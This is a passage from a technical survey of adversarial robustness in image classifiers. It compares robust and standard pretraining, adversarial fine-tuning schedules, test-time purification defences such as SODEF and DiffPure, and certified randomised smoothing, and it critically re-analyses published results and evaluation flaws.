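Adversarial fine-tuning encourages a network to keep its robust features, but clean fine-tuning does not. The clean run may therefore erase robustness that the adversarial run would have kept and increased, and the calculation would then count this robustness as added. Replacing the robust weights with standard ones and keeping the adversarial fine-tuning is a better test of what the pretraining contributed. Hua and colleagues ran this comparison too, though for a different purpose.

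| Method (Swin-B, Caltech256) | Adversarial fine-tuning from standard weights | Loss compared with robust weights | Inherited, by the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 34.77% | 14.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Adapter | 10.27% | 42.5 points | 3.9 points |
| LoRA | 0.28% | 50.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Bias tuning | 1.44% | 51.0 points | 0.8 points |
| VPT | 18.36% | 34.7 points | 11.5 points |
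| Linear probing | 0.60% | 53.9 points | 47.1 points |

For full fine-tuning, the robust weights added 14.4 points when combined with the defence, about 29% of the final score. The clean run, which had no defence, suggests that they added almost nothing on their own, since an undefended network with standard weights would also score close to zero at this bound. The interaction between the weights and the defence is therefore about 14 points. The two measures of the weights' contribution roughly agree only for linear probing.

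Some of the losses in the table are inflated. With standard weights, LoRA and bias tuning reached clean accuracies of 0.29% and 1.44%, so these runs failed to train, though better settings might have worked. Full fine-tuning reached 62.71%, which makes its loss of 14.4 points more trustworthy. The robust Swin-B may also have been pretrained on more images than the standard one. Hua and colleagues describe both models as pretrained on ImageNet-1k, but a later paper that took its robust Swin-B from the same public collection lists it as pretrained first on the larger ImageNet-22k.

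Robust weights gave higher robust accuracy than standard weights with every method, on both architectures and both datasets. Linear probing from standard weights never reached 5%. Full fine-tuning worked best for standard weights, which nearly matched robust weights for ViT-B on CIFAR-10 (50.45% versus 51.62%).

Hua and colleagues also used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to test whether a much larger pretraining set could replace robust pretraining. With their recipe, it could not. After full adversarial fine-tuning on Caltech256, ViT-B reached a robust accuracy of 5.29% from CLIP weights, 25.91% from standard ImageNet weights and 36.68% from robust ones. But the CLIP network had trouble learning the task itself, with a clean accuracy of only 37.16%. CLIP was also pretrained on a different task from the ImageNet model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of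 more data.

### What a frozen network can keep

Linear probing preserves robustness only if the frozen features are stable on the new images. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a condition for this. Let d be the greatest Euclidean distance that a permitted change can move the network's features for a picture. For each class j other than the one that the network chose, let m_j be the chosen class's lead in score, and v_j the length of the difference between the two classes' weights in the final layer. No permitted change can alter the network's answer as long as

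$$d \le \min_{j}\, \frac{m_j}{v_j}.$$

A prediction is therefore better protected when the features move less or when the top class has a larger lead over the others. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In a transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, only 13.4% of the images met it, though 42.2% survived a PGD attack.

Nern and colleagues also measured how much robustness remained after three kinds of clean fine-tuning from robust models:

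| Transfer and test bound | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing, then full |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.2% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 15.8% | 38.4% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST, 1/255 | 0% | 63.5% | 73.9% |

In the transfers from ImageNet, freezing the features gave the least robust network, probably because Nern and colleagues enlarged the small target pictures to 256 by 256 pixels, which made them unlike the pretraining photographs. The same attack moved the features about 12 times as far on enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures as on ImageNet ones. Enlarging the pictures to only 128 pixels raised the robust accuracy of linear probing from 16% to 57% but lowered clean accuracy by six points. The inherited share can therefore change greatly with a preprocessing choice, even with the same pretrained weights and update method.

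#### Retraining chosen blocks

In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided ResNet and VGG convolutional networks into six blocks each and trained each network on either clean or adversarial images. They then reset some blocks to random weights and retrained those blocks on the other kind of image while keeping the rest frozen.

On CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining the early blocks of a standard network made it much more robust, while retraining only the late blocks did not. Conversely, clean retraining of a robust network's first two blocks removed its robustness and barely changed its clean accuracy. In a layer-by-layer test on ResNet-18, the gains levelled off after the first seven layers. This helps explain why adversarial linear probing fails from standard weights, since it can't change the early features. The four intermediate methods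 can change what happens in earlier layers, and in Hua and colleagues' experiments they reached between 29% and 48% on CIFAR-10 from standard weights.

Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness, but this is too strong for ImageNet, where their results show that the middle blocks also matter. Giving a block random weights also discards its useful pretrained features. The experiment therefore shows which blocks can acquire robustness when trained from scratch, and ordinary fine-tuning may behave differently. They tested with 200 steps of PGD and argue that stronger attacks were unnecessary because they cared only about relative differences. But if retraining some blocks masks gradients more than retraining others, the relative differences will be wrong too.

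### A robust starting point for the final layer

Fine-tuning normally starts with random weights in the final layer, even when the rest of the network is robust. Because adversarial linear probing did well on Caltech256, Hua and colleagues used it to train the final layer before adversarial fine-tuning, a method they call Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI). RoLI raised robust accuracy by an average of 2.44 points and clean accuracy by an average of 3.88 points across four fine-tuning methods and five datasets.

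The comparison gave RoLI more compute than the baseline, because RoLI needs two rounds of adversarial training instead of one. Generating the attacks takes most of the compute in adversarial training, so updating only the final layer saves little. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025), RoLI took 749 minutes on the Stanford Dogs dataset, while a single round took 380 minutes on average.

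With the compute for two rounds, a user could instead train one network by linear probing and another by full fine-tuning, and keep the better one. Hua and colleagues' scores for Swin-B allow an estimate of how well this would work.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | RoLI, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.12% | 37.30% | 60.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.62% | 25.46% | 37.38% |
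| Caltech256 | 49.13% | 54.47% | 55.42% |
| CUB200 (birds) | 31.55% | 24.56% | 32.03% |
| Stanford Dogs | 24.79% | 45.45% | 45.57% |
| Mean | 40.04% | 37.45% | 46.25% |

RoLI beats ordinary full fine-tuning by 6.2 points on average, the largest gain of the four methods. But keeping the better of the two single-round networks on each dataset would give a mean of 45.24%, so RoLI's advantage at roughly equal compute is about one point.

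Two-thirds of the 6.2 points come from Stanford Dogs, where RoLI scored only 0.12 points higher than linear probing alone. Clean accuracy was 91.55% in both cases, so the second round seems to have changed almost nothing. The Stanford Dogs images also come from ImageNet, so the pretrained network was probably trained on many of the test images. This favours any method that leaves the network's features unchanged.

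Before full adversarial fine-tuning, Hua and colleagues also tried training the final layer on clean images, which takes much less compute than training it adversarially. This gave 52.85% on Caltech256, or 3.7 of RoLI's 6.3-point gain. More than half of the gain there came from starting with a trained final layer, even one trained only on clean images. On CIFAR-10, clean training gave only 0.2 of RoLI's 1.7-point gain.

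RoLI's learning-rate search was also wider, with values ten times lower than the baseline's. This probably mattered little for full fine-tuning, because the baseline's best rate lay inside its own search range on all five datasets.

When Zhao and Bagchi reran RoLI on Stanford Dogs, its second round lowered the score at 4/255 from 68.96%, with adversarial linear probing alone, to 64.64%. At 8/255, the complete procedure scored 36.56%, slightly below the 37.18% that bias tuning reached in a single round.

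### Harm from standard pretraining

Standard weights can also be a worse start than random ones. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on seven datasets from random weights and from ImageNet weights, without adversarial training. They attacked the networks at a bound of 0.5, presumably 0.5/255, which is one-sixteenth of the usual 8/255. At the usual bound, accuracy would have been near zero from either start, which would have hidden the difference.

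| Dataset | Random weights, PGD | ImageNet weights, PGD | Random weights, AutoAttack | ImageNet weights, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.33% | 1.34% | 18.61% | 0.41% |
| Pets | 40.23% | 15.70% | 5.61% | 1.04% |
| Cars | 53.61% | 18.57% | 3.46% | 2.46% |
| Flowers | 55.96% | 27.86% | 3.48% | 11.35% |

Under PGD, the ImageNet weights lowered robust accuracy on all seven datasets, even where they greatly improved clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, most of these gaps shrank and the one on Flowers reversed, although the paper's text says that the fine-tuned network did worse by every measure. The loss was still 18 points on CIFAR-10 but only one point on Cars. PGD evidently overestimated the robustness of the networks trained from random weights. On five of the seven datasets, a single-step attack succeeded against these networks slightly more often than ten-step PGD did, which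 is a warning sign of gradient masking.

Zhang, Sang and colleagues attribute the weakness of fine-tuned networks to non-robust features, patterns that help to identify a class but are easy for an attacker to alter. To test this, they computed a single perturbation that fooled the ImageNet model on most pictures and added it to the target images. It fooled the fine-tuned networks far more than those trained from random weights. This is good evidence that some of the weakness came from the pretrained model. The problem was generally worse on datasets that looked less like ImageNet.

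They also tested adversarial training at each stage, which gives a complete two-by-two comparison for robust pretraining and adversarial fine-tuning. These are PGD scores at the same small bound:

| Dataset and pretraining | Clean fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 1.34% | 74.53% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 66.10% | 86.93% |
| Pets, standard | 15.70% | 31.56% |
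| Pets, robust | 75.44% | 64.49% |

On CIFAR-10, the robust network kept 66.10% robust accuracy after full clean fine-tuning, which is 76% of its final score. Hua and colleagues' Swin-B kept less than 1% on the same dataset at 8/255. The first result used a weaker attack, which makes a large inherited share much more likely, though the architectures and training also differ.

On Pets, adversarial fine-tuning helped the standard network by 15.9 points and hurt the robust one by 11.0, a reversal like the one Hendrycks and colleagues found with Forward Correction. These experiments don't include adversarial training from random weights, so they can't show whether standard pretraining also harms a defended network. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, standard pretraining helped defended networks by three to four points.

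### Delayed learning and a gradual bound

Zhang, Sang and colleagues' network classified only 40.28% of clean Pets images correctly after adversarial fine-tuning from standard weights, compared with 89.78% after clean fine-tuning. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that such failures are common. They fine-tuned six standard models on five small datasets for 50 epochs. In a preliminary experiment with ViT and Swin, adversarial fine-tuning at 4/255 lowered clean accuracy by at least ten points on every dataset. At 8/255, some networks ended below 5%.

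They trace the problem to a delay in learning. In clean fine-tuning, accuracy rises from the first epoch. With a 4/255 attack, validation accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, about epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft, which left the network much less time to learn. They argue that the attack distorts the features the network needs for the new task before it has learned to use them. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy, with a correlation above 90%.

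Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, raises the training bound gradually. If ε_g is the target bound and t the epoch, the bound in use is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\varepsilon_g\cdot\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[2pt] 1 & t\ge T_2,\end{cases}$$

with T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. The network first learns the task on clean images, then faces increasingly strong attacks, and trains at the full bound for roughly the last quarter of the run. Debenedetti and colleagues' warm-up for training from random weights is similar but has no clean phase.

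At 4/255, the schedule raised Swin's clean accuracy on Aircraft from 7.7% to 73.8% and its robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was similar, at 31.4%. The schedule improved clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, but the fixed bound gave higher robust accuracy in nine of them, mostly where training with it had succeeded. At 8/255, where training with the fixed bound usually failed, the schedule gave higher robust accuracy in 27 of the 30.

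Ngnawé and colleagues also report "expected robustness", the average accuracy over all bounds from zero to the target. It improved in every combination. The metric suits users who expect attacks of varying strength, but it includes clean accuracy, the schedule's main advantage, so it can rise while accuracy at the target bound falls.

Clean training before the attacks isn't enough by itself. For Swin on Cars at 4/255, switching straight to the full bound after 12 clean epochs gave 1.4% robust accuracy, compared with 43.2% for increasing the bound gradually. The network had already learned the task, so a slow start can't be the only cause of failure.

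The baseline might also improve with more training. A network that begins to learn after epoch 30 could do much better in a run of 100 or 200 epochs, and the main results don't include a run that long. Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay only for the fixed bound and reused them for the schedule, which should favour the baseline. But they limited each search to 30 minutes and used a method that abandons trials with poor early results, which could discard good settings when learning is delayed.

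#### The schedule with robust weights

Repeating the experiment with robust models gave a different result. These are the robust accuracies for Swin on Aircraft at 4/255:

| Pretraining | Fixed bound | Gradual bound |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| Robust | 56.5% | 49.9% |

The schedule adds 27.2 points to the standard network but subtracts 6.6 from the robust one, an interaction of −33.8 points. A likely reason is that the clean epochs erase some of the inherited robustness, as full clean fine-tuning did in Hua and colleagues' experiments. Fewer epochs at the full bound could also contribute.

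With the fixed bound, robust pretraining appears to add 51.7 points. When each network uses the bound that suits it, the gap is 24.5 points. More than half of the apparent benefit therefore came from a baseline that had failed to train, the same problem as with vision transformers trained from random weights.

The schedule also changes how CLIP weights compare with standard ImageNet weights. With a fixed bound of 8/255 on Caltech256, ViT-B reached 7.29% robust accuracy from CLIP weights and 19.52% from ImageNet weights, in line with what Hua and colleagues found. With the schedule, it reached 33.70% from CLIP weights and 26.89% from ImageNet weights, and CLIP was also ahead on the other four datasets. CLIP's earlier poor results were therefore due at least partly to the fine-tuning recipe.

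### One-step and multi-step fine-tuning

Starting from robust weights can also make adversarial training work with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs less computation than PGD because it takes one large step instead of several small ones. Training from random weights with FGSM often causes catastrophic overfitting, where the network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks. Zhao and Bagchi saw this in a ResNet-50 at 8/255, but found no sign of it when they fine-tuned robust transformers at the same bound.

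When Zhao and Bagchi replaced seven-step PGD with FGSM, their Swin-B networks trained in a quarter of the time and lost an average of 0.39 points of robust accuracy at 4/255 and 1.39 at 8/255, across five datasets and four fine-tuning methods. Under AutoAttack, on 1,000 images from each of two datasets, the average difference was at most 0.5 points. They report the highest robust accuracy each network reached on the test images, which raises all the scores somewhat and could hide a late collapse, but their training curves at these bounds were stable.

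The limits of this stability depend on how much of the network changes. On Caltech256, full fine-tuning suffered catastrophic overfitting at 16/255, while linear probing remained stable even at 32/255. This makes sense if the overfitting requires changes to the features, which linear probing keeps fixed.

Robust weights also removed the need for GradAlign, an extra training term that keeps gradients consistent around each image to prevent this kind of overfitting. Earlier work had reported that it added more than ten points of robust accuracy when training from random weights. In fine-tuning on Caltech256 at 8/255, FGSM averaged 53.68% both with and without GradAlign, which increased training time by 51%. It is uncertain how much GradAlign's benefit depends on the starting weights, because the two results come from different networks and papers. All the fine-tuned networks started from robust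 weights, so it isn't clear whether the stability comes from the robustness of those weights or from pretraining in general. Repeating the FGSM runs from standard weights, with a bound that increases gradually so that the networks learn the task, would help separate these two explanations.

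## Defences added at test time to an already trained model

A test-time defence acts only when the classifier receives an image, so the pretrained part is the whole trained classifier, called the static model. The natural control is the static model without the defence, with each version tested against the strongest attack available for it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) ran this control on nine published defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. None of the defences improved a static model that was already robust, and four made it weaker.

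### Purification, adaptation and how to attack them

Input purification alters the picture before classification to try to remove whatever an attacker added. Model adaptation instead adjusts the classifier's weights or intermediate values for each input. Both usually run an optimisation or other loop on every picture, which is slow. The nine defences took between 2 and 518 times as long as their static models.

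The loops also make gradient-based attacks harder, because the gradient has to pass back through every step. This can take more memory than a GPU has, and the gradient may shrink to almost nothing. The standard workaround is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence as usual but replaces its gradient with that of a simpler function, usually the identity function. If the defence is random, expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several runs. Researchers often combine these methods with APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD.

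### Nine defences and their static models

The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except for closed-loop control, which the re-evaluation tested at 2/255. The last column is the re-evaluated score minus the static model's score, in percentage points.

| Defence | First author | Reported | Re-evaluated | Static model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Kang | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | −1.7 |
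| HD | Wu | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | −2.0 |
| AID-purifier | Hwang | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | −5.5 |
| Self-supervised reversal | Mao | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | −1.0 |
| Anti-adversary | Alfarra | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 0.0 |
| Closed-loop control | Chen | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 5.6 |
| Self-supervised purification | Shi | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7 |
| ATLD+ | Qian | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4.9 |
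| ADP | Yoon | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 33.7 |

Croce and colleagues got the 34.5% for closed-loop control when they reproduced the original test, for which the inventors had claimed 50%. Mao's defence ran with batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have made it less effective.

When Croce and colleagues state the number of test images, it is usually 1,000, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Without the per-image results, a loss of one or two points is too small to prove that a defence does harm. The finding that the defences bring no gain is better supported, because attacks probably miss more adversarial examples on a complicated defence than on a plain network, which would inflate the defended model's score.

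The anti-adversary defence could not have helped, because it changes the picture to raise the classifier's confidence in the class it has already chosen, which leaves the decision the same. The higher confidence only masks gradients, which explains the high reported score. Under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class, the model scored 66.6% both with and without the defence. Images made by attacking the static model lowered both scores to 63.7%.

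ADP improved robustness, since its static model had none. But its 33.7% is about ten points below the AutoAttack score of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, and ADP takes 176 times as long as its static model. Comparing a defence with its own static model shows whether it helps that classifier, but someone choosing what to use also needs to compare it with the best static classifier available.

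#### One defence on several classifiers

Each row of the table pairs a different defence with a different classifier, so the table cannot establish that test-time defences help weak classifiers but not robust ones. HD is more informative, because Croce and colleagues added it to three adversarially trained networks. HD alters each image to increase the loss summed over all classes, on the theory that this weakens wrong predictions more than correct ones.

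| Static model | Alone | With HD, attack made on the static model | With HD, worst of two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, Gowal | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| WideResNet, Carmon | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| ResNet-18, Andriushchenko | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

With the weaker attack, HD appears to add 2.9, 6.3 and 9.1 points, and the gain is larger for less robust classifiers. This pattern would be a clear interaction between the defence and the classifier's training. The additional attack, made against a shortened version of HD, reduces the three effects to −2.0, 0.0 and 0.2. The gap between the largest and smallest effect shrinks from 6.2 points to 2.2, so about two-thirds of the apparent interaction came from the weaker attack, and the rest could be sampling error.

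AID-purifier seemed to help on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where it raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, or to 25.0% under a longer attack. But Croce and colleagues could reach more than 40% with standard adversarial training alone, so the defence was partly making up for an unusually weak static model.

### How unaltered images made SODEF look better

SODEF passes the features from a trained network through a neural ODE, a layer whose output is the solution of a differential equation. The equation is designed so that slightly different inputs settle towards the same stable point, which should cancel small perturbations. Kang's group added this layer to a network trained with TRADES and reported 57.76% accuracy under attack, compared with 53.69% for the TRADES network alone. Both figures came from AutoAttack, so the comparison looked fair.

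As part of the evaluation, the group ran a transfer attack, testing SODEF on the images AutoAttack returned when run on the static network. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example or if the network already misclassifies the image. The static network resisted AutoAttack on 53.9% of the images in the re-evaluation, so more than half of the transferred images were clean. On these images the test measured SODEF's ordinary accuracy, so SODEF could hardly have scored below the static model.

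The other images were also weak, because AutoAttack stops once the network gives a wrong answer and doesn't go on to raise the network's confidence in it. Such an image may lie just past the static network's class boundary, so a network with a slightly different boundary can classify it correctly.

Croce and colleagues repeated the transfer with APGD, which returned the most harmful image it found even if that image did not fool the static network. They used three losses and counted SODEF as beaten if any resulting image fooled it.

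| Test on 1,000 images | ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 | ℓ2 bound of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Static model, AutoAttack | 53.9% | 59.1% |
| SODEF, images from AutoAttack | 60.9% | 66.8% |
| SODEF, images from APGD | 52.2% | 58.2% |

SODEF's gain of 7.0 points became a loss of 1.7 points under the usual perturbation bound. Its effect also reversed on a larger static network, which had a robust accuracy of 66.56% alone. Adding SODEF reportedly raised this to 71.28%, but the result was 64.20% when the model had to classify each image correctly under both attacks.

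*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) identifies a separate fault in the direct attack on SODEF. The attack estimated gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards but can accumulate numerical errors. When Lee and Kim computed the gradients directly, AutoAttack alone reduced SODEF's accuracy to 49.28%, more than four points below the static model's.

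Transferred AutoAttack images also made HD and Mao's defence look more robust than they are. Mao's group had reported 67.79% accuracy under AutoAttack and 63.83% under a single ordinary attack. A suite that looks weaker than a single attack is a warning sign, and the clean images that AutoAttack returned explain the result here.

Some changes to a trained classifier avoid these problems. In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) use the training images to find the most robust directions in the last layer's features. They do this once, then project the final weights onto those directions. The result is an ordinary network of the same size and speed, so the same attacks suit both versions. They report consistent gains over the base models on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

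### Purifying with a diffusion model

In these defences, the added part is usually small compared with the classifier. Diffusion purification adds a second large pretrained network, a diffusion model that has learned to remove noise from pictures. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It first mixes random noise into the possibly attacked picture x_a:

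$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon .$$

Here ε is Gaussian noise, and a larger t* makes α smaller and the image noisier. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise should be strong enough to mask the attacker's changes but weak enough to leave the object recognisable.

With a standard WideResNet on CIFAR-10, DiffPure scored 70.64% robust accuracy at 8/255, 5.4 points above the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. Nie and colleagues also list DiffPure as using no extra data. This is fair for the images, because they trained the diffusion model on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't account for the additional network or the computation used to train it.

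#### Better gradients, lower scores

DiffPure's original evaluation also used the adjoint method. Lee and Kim replaced it with a surrogate that removes the same noise in fewer steps, so that its gradient fits in memory. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.84% under PGD with EOT. AutoAttack was weaker even with the better gradients, leaving accuracy at 63.60%.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computes the exact gradient through the full purification process. It stores the image after each step and recomputes the step when the gradient reaches it, which roughly doubles the running time but keeps the memory for gradients constant. DiffPure scored 42.75% against this attack on 510 images.

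| Purifier on CIFAR-10 | Earlier score | Later score | Gradient in the later attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 70.64% | 42.75% | Exact |
| GDMP, a guided diffusion purifier | 75.59% | 24.06% | Surrogate |
| Energy-based purifier | 54.90% | 6.08% | Exact |

The energy-based purifier makes 1,500 small random changes to a picture to make it more typical. Du and colleagues used a retrained version with smoother internal functions. That version still had 49.8% accuracy under the older BPDA attack, so the retraining explains little of the drop.

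BPDA does even worse against DiffPure, at 86.08% in Du and colleagues' tests. A likely reason, given in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), is that BPDA usually assumes the purifier returns nearly the same picture. This is roughly true of blurring or JPEG compression, but diffusion purifiers change even clean pictures considerably.

Other evaluations have produced similar figures. *ADBM* (2024) measured between 42% and 49% for a shortened DiffPure with different amounts of noise, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another estimate of 45.83%. Most of these scores are real improvements on a standard classifier, which scored zero when tested as ADP's static model. But DiffPure, which had appeared to beat an adversarially trained network by 5 points, is now more than 20 points behind that network's 65.24%. The network was trained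 on images from a generative model, so on this evidence a generative model is more useful for supplying training images than for cleaning up test images.

#### How many attempts count

A purifier's random noise, like that in Ensemble Everything Everywhere, can change the answer from one run to the next. Suppose an image fools the defence with probability q on each run. The chance that it succeeds at least once in N attempts is

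$$1-(1-q)^N .$$

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten succeeds 65% of the time, but a majority vote over many runs would nearly always be right. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that testing one run per image understates the risk from attackers who can resubmit a picture. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) counted repeated attempts and corrected faults in earlier gradient code, and found that robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. Majority voting restored part of it, but a different attack, which spreads smooth changes over many pixels, reduced accuracy to close to zero even with voting.

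The scoring rule can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues ran the same attack but averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications per image, accuracy was 61.57%. A static model gives the same answer every time, so repeated attempts affect only the defended model's accuracy. The threat model therefore has to include the number of runs.

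Work on newer defences has applied some of these lessons. *NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim's approach, with 20 random runs per gradient, but it measures robust accuracy on 512 images, so the standard error is about 2.2 points when accuracy is near 50%.

### Swapping the parts of a purifier

DiffPure joins separately trained parts, so researchers can replace one at a time. Nie and colleagues kept the diffusion model and the classifier and changed only the procedure for removing noise. A version without random noise in the denoising steps scored 39.86%, against 70.64% for the standard version, and they concluded that randomness makes the defence more robust. Under later attacks, the standard version scored only 42.75% to 46.84%, close to the less random version's original score. Most of the 31-point effect may therefore have come from the difficulty of attacking a random process, although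 attacks with better gradients might lower the less random version's score too.

The effect of swapping the classifier also depends on the attack. On ImageNet at 4/255, the original scores were 40.93% with a ResNet-50 and 44.39% with a WideResNet-50-2, a gap of 3.5 points. Du and colleagues measured 22% and 34% using exact gradients and 50 purifications. The choice of classifier may matter more than it first seemed, but they attacked only 100 images, so the 12-point gap is about two standard errors.

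They also changed the denoiser's training images, using a simpler type of diffusion model and keeping the CIFAR-10 classifier the same.

| Denoiser's training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 35.48% |
| CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 90.43% | 37.89% |
| Food photographs | 82.75% | 7.65% |

Using a denoiser trained on food images lowered clean accuracy by 8 points but robust accuracy by 28. How well purification works therefore depends on the denoiser's training data. The ImageNet pictures added in CINIC-10 made no clear difference, since the 2.4-point gap is less than one standard error of the difference.

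The added part can also have components of its own. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests a diffusion purifier for AI agents that read web pages. The purifier estimates from each input where to clean and how much noise to use. On 60 shop pages, removing the masks that mark where to clean lowered robust accuracy from 87.5% to 84.2%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.7 to 9.2 points, and the paper concludes that the robustness on these pages came from the overall noise level. The attacker in this test didn't know about the defence. In a separate test on JPEG compression, a defence that needs less computation, an attack designed for it cut the defence's score from 40.0% to 8.3%. The purifier's high scores are therefore weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

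### A certificate from two pretrained networks

For small changes, one family of test-time defences avoids the dependence on attacks. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to a picture many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If f is the underlying classifier, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\delta)=c\big],\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

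When the top class wins with probability at least p, where p is more than one half, no change with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a class that wins on 97.7% of noisy copies gives R ≈ 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The reason is that a small shift of the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the class probabilities only by a limited amount.

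Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from a small statistical error in p, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. Gradient masking can't inflate certified accuracy, because calculating it doesn't involve an attack.

An ordinary classifier fails on noisy copies, so *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) placed a specially trained denoiser in front of it. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and classifier together form a new base classifier f. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a public diffusion model as the denoiser and ran it once per noisy copy. With a public ImageNet classifier and no new training, the paper certified 71.1% of 1,000 test images at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above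 the previous best.

The earlier methods in that ImageNet comparison used no extra data, while the new method's classifier, a large transformer called BEiT, was pretrained on additional data. There is no ImageNet run without that data, so the 14-point difference could come from the denoiser, the better classifier or both.

#### The classifier swap on CIFAR-10

Carlini and colleagues did separate these on CIFAR-10. The diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10, and so was one of the two classifiers, a WideResNet. The other was a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They also fine-tuned each classifier on images that had been noised and then denoised. These are the certified accuracies:

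| Classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 55.7% | 26.1% |
| ViT | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| WideResNet, fine-tuned | 63.8% | 36.4% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 65.5% | 35.5% |

At a radius of 0.5, the ViT leads by 7.3 points before fine-tuning and by 1.7 after it, an interaction of −5.6 points. At 1.0, it leads by 6.0 points before fine-tuning and trails by 0.9 after it. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ViT's lead to its greater robustness to the slightly unnatural images that the denoiser produces. Fine-tuning adapts the WideResNet to these images without any outside images, and its 63.8% exceeds the 60.4% of the best earlier method without extra data. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the same mismatch between denoised and natural images.

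The swap between the WideResNet and the ViT doesn't isolate the effect of the extra data, because the models also differ in architecture and size. The ViT has 87 million weights and the WideResNet has 36 million. Pretraining the same WideResNet on ImageNet-21k would give a closer match.

#### Changing the denoiser

Changing the denoiser can also reduce the ViT's lead. Carlini and colleagues compared their single denoising step with a multi-step procedure that adds no further randomness. The scores below are uncertified accuracies on noisy images with σ = 1.0.

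| | One step | Several steps |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 35.8% | 53.8% |
| ViT | 50.8% | 54.0% |

The ViT appears to contribute 15 points with one-step denoising but contributes 0.2 with the better procedure, which runs the diffusion model 35 times per image instead of once. Ablating only the classifier or only the denoiser would not have shown this.

Training a denoiser on a wider range of noise levels also improves accuracy, even when the training images stay the same. At σ = 0.5, the ViT classified 60.1% of images correctly after denoising by a model trained only on that noise level, and 72.3% after denoising by the standard model, which was trained on a wide range of levels. So part of the standard model's advantage over earlier denoisers comes from the range of noise in its training.

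The certificate covers only small ℓ2 changes, and computing it is slow. At the reported speed of 825 images a second, processing the 100,000 noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 picture takes about two minutes.

### What training from scratch would test

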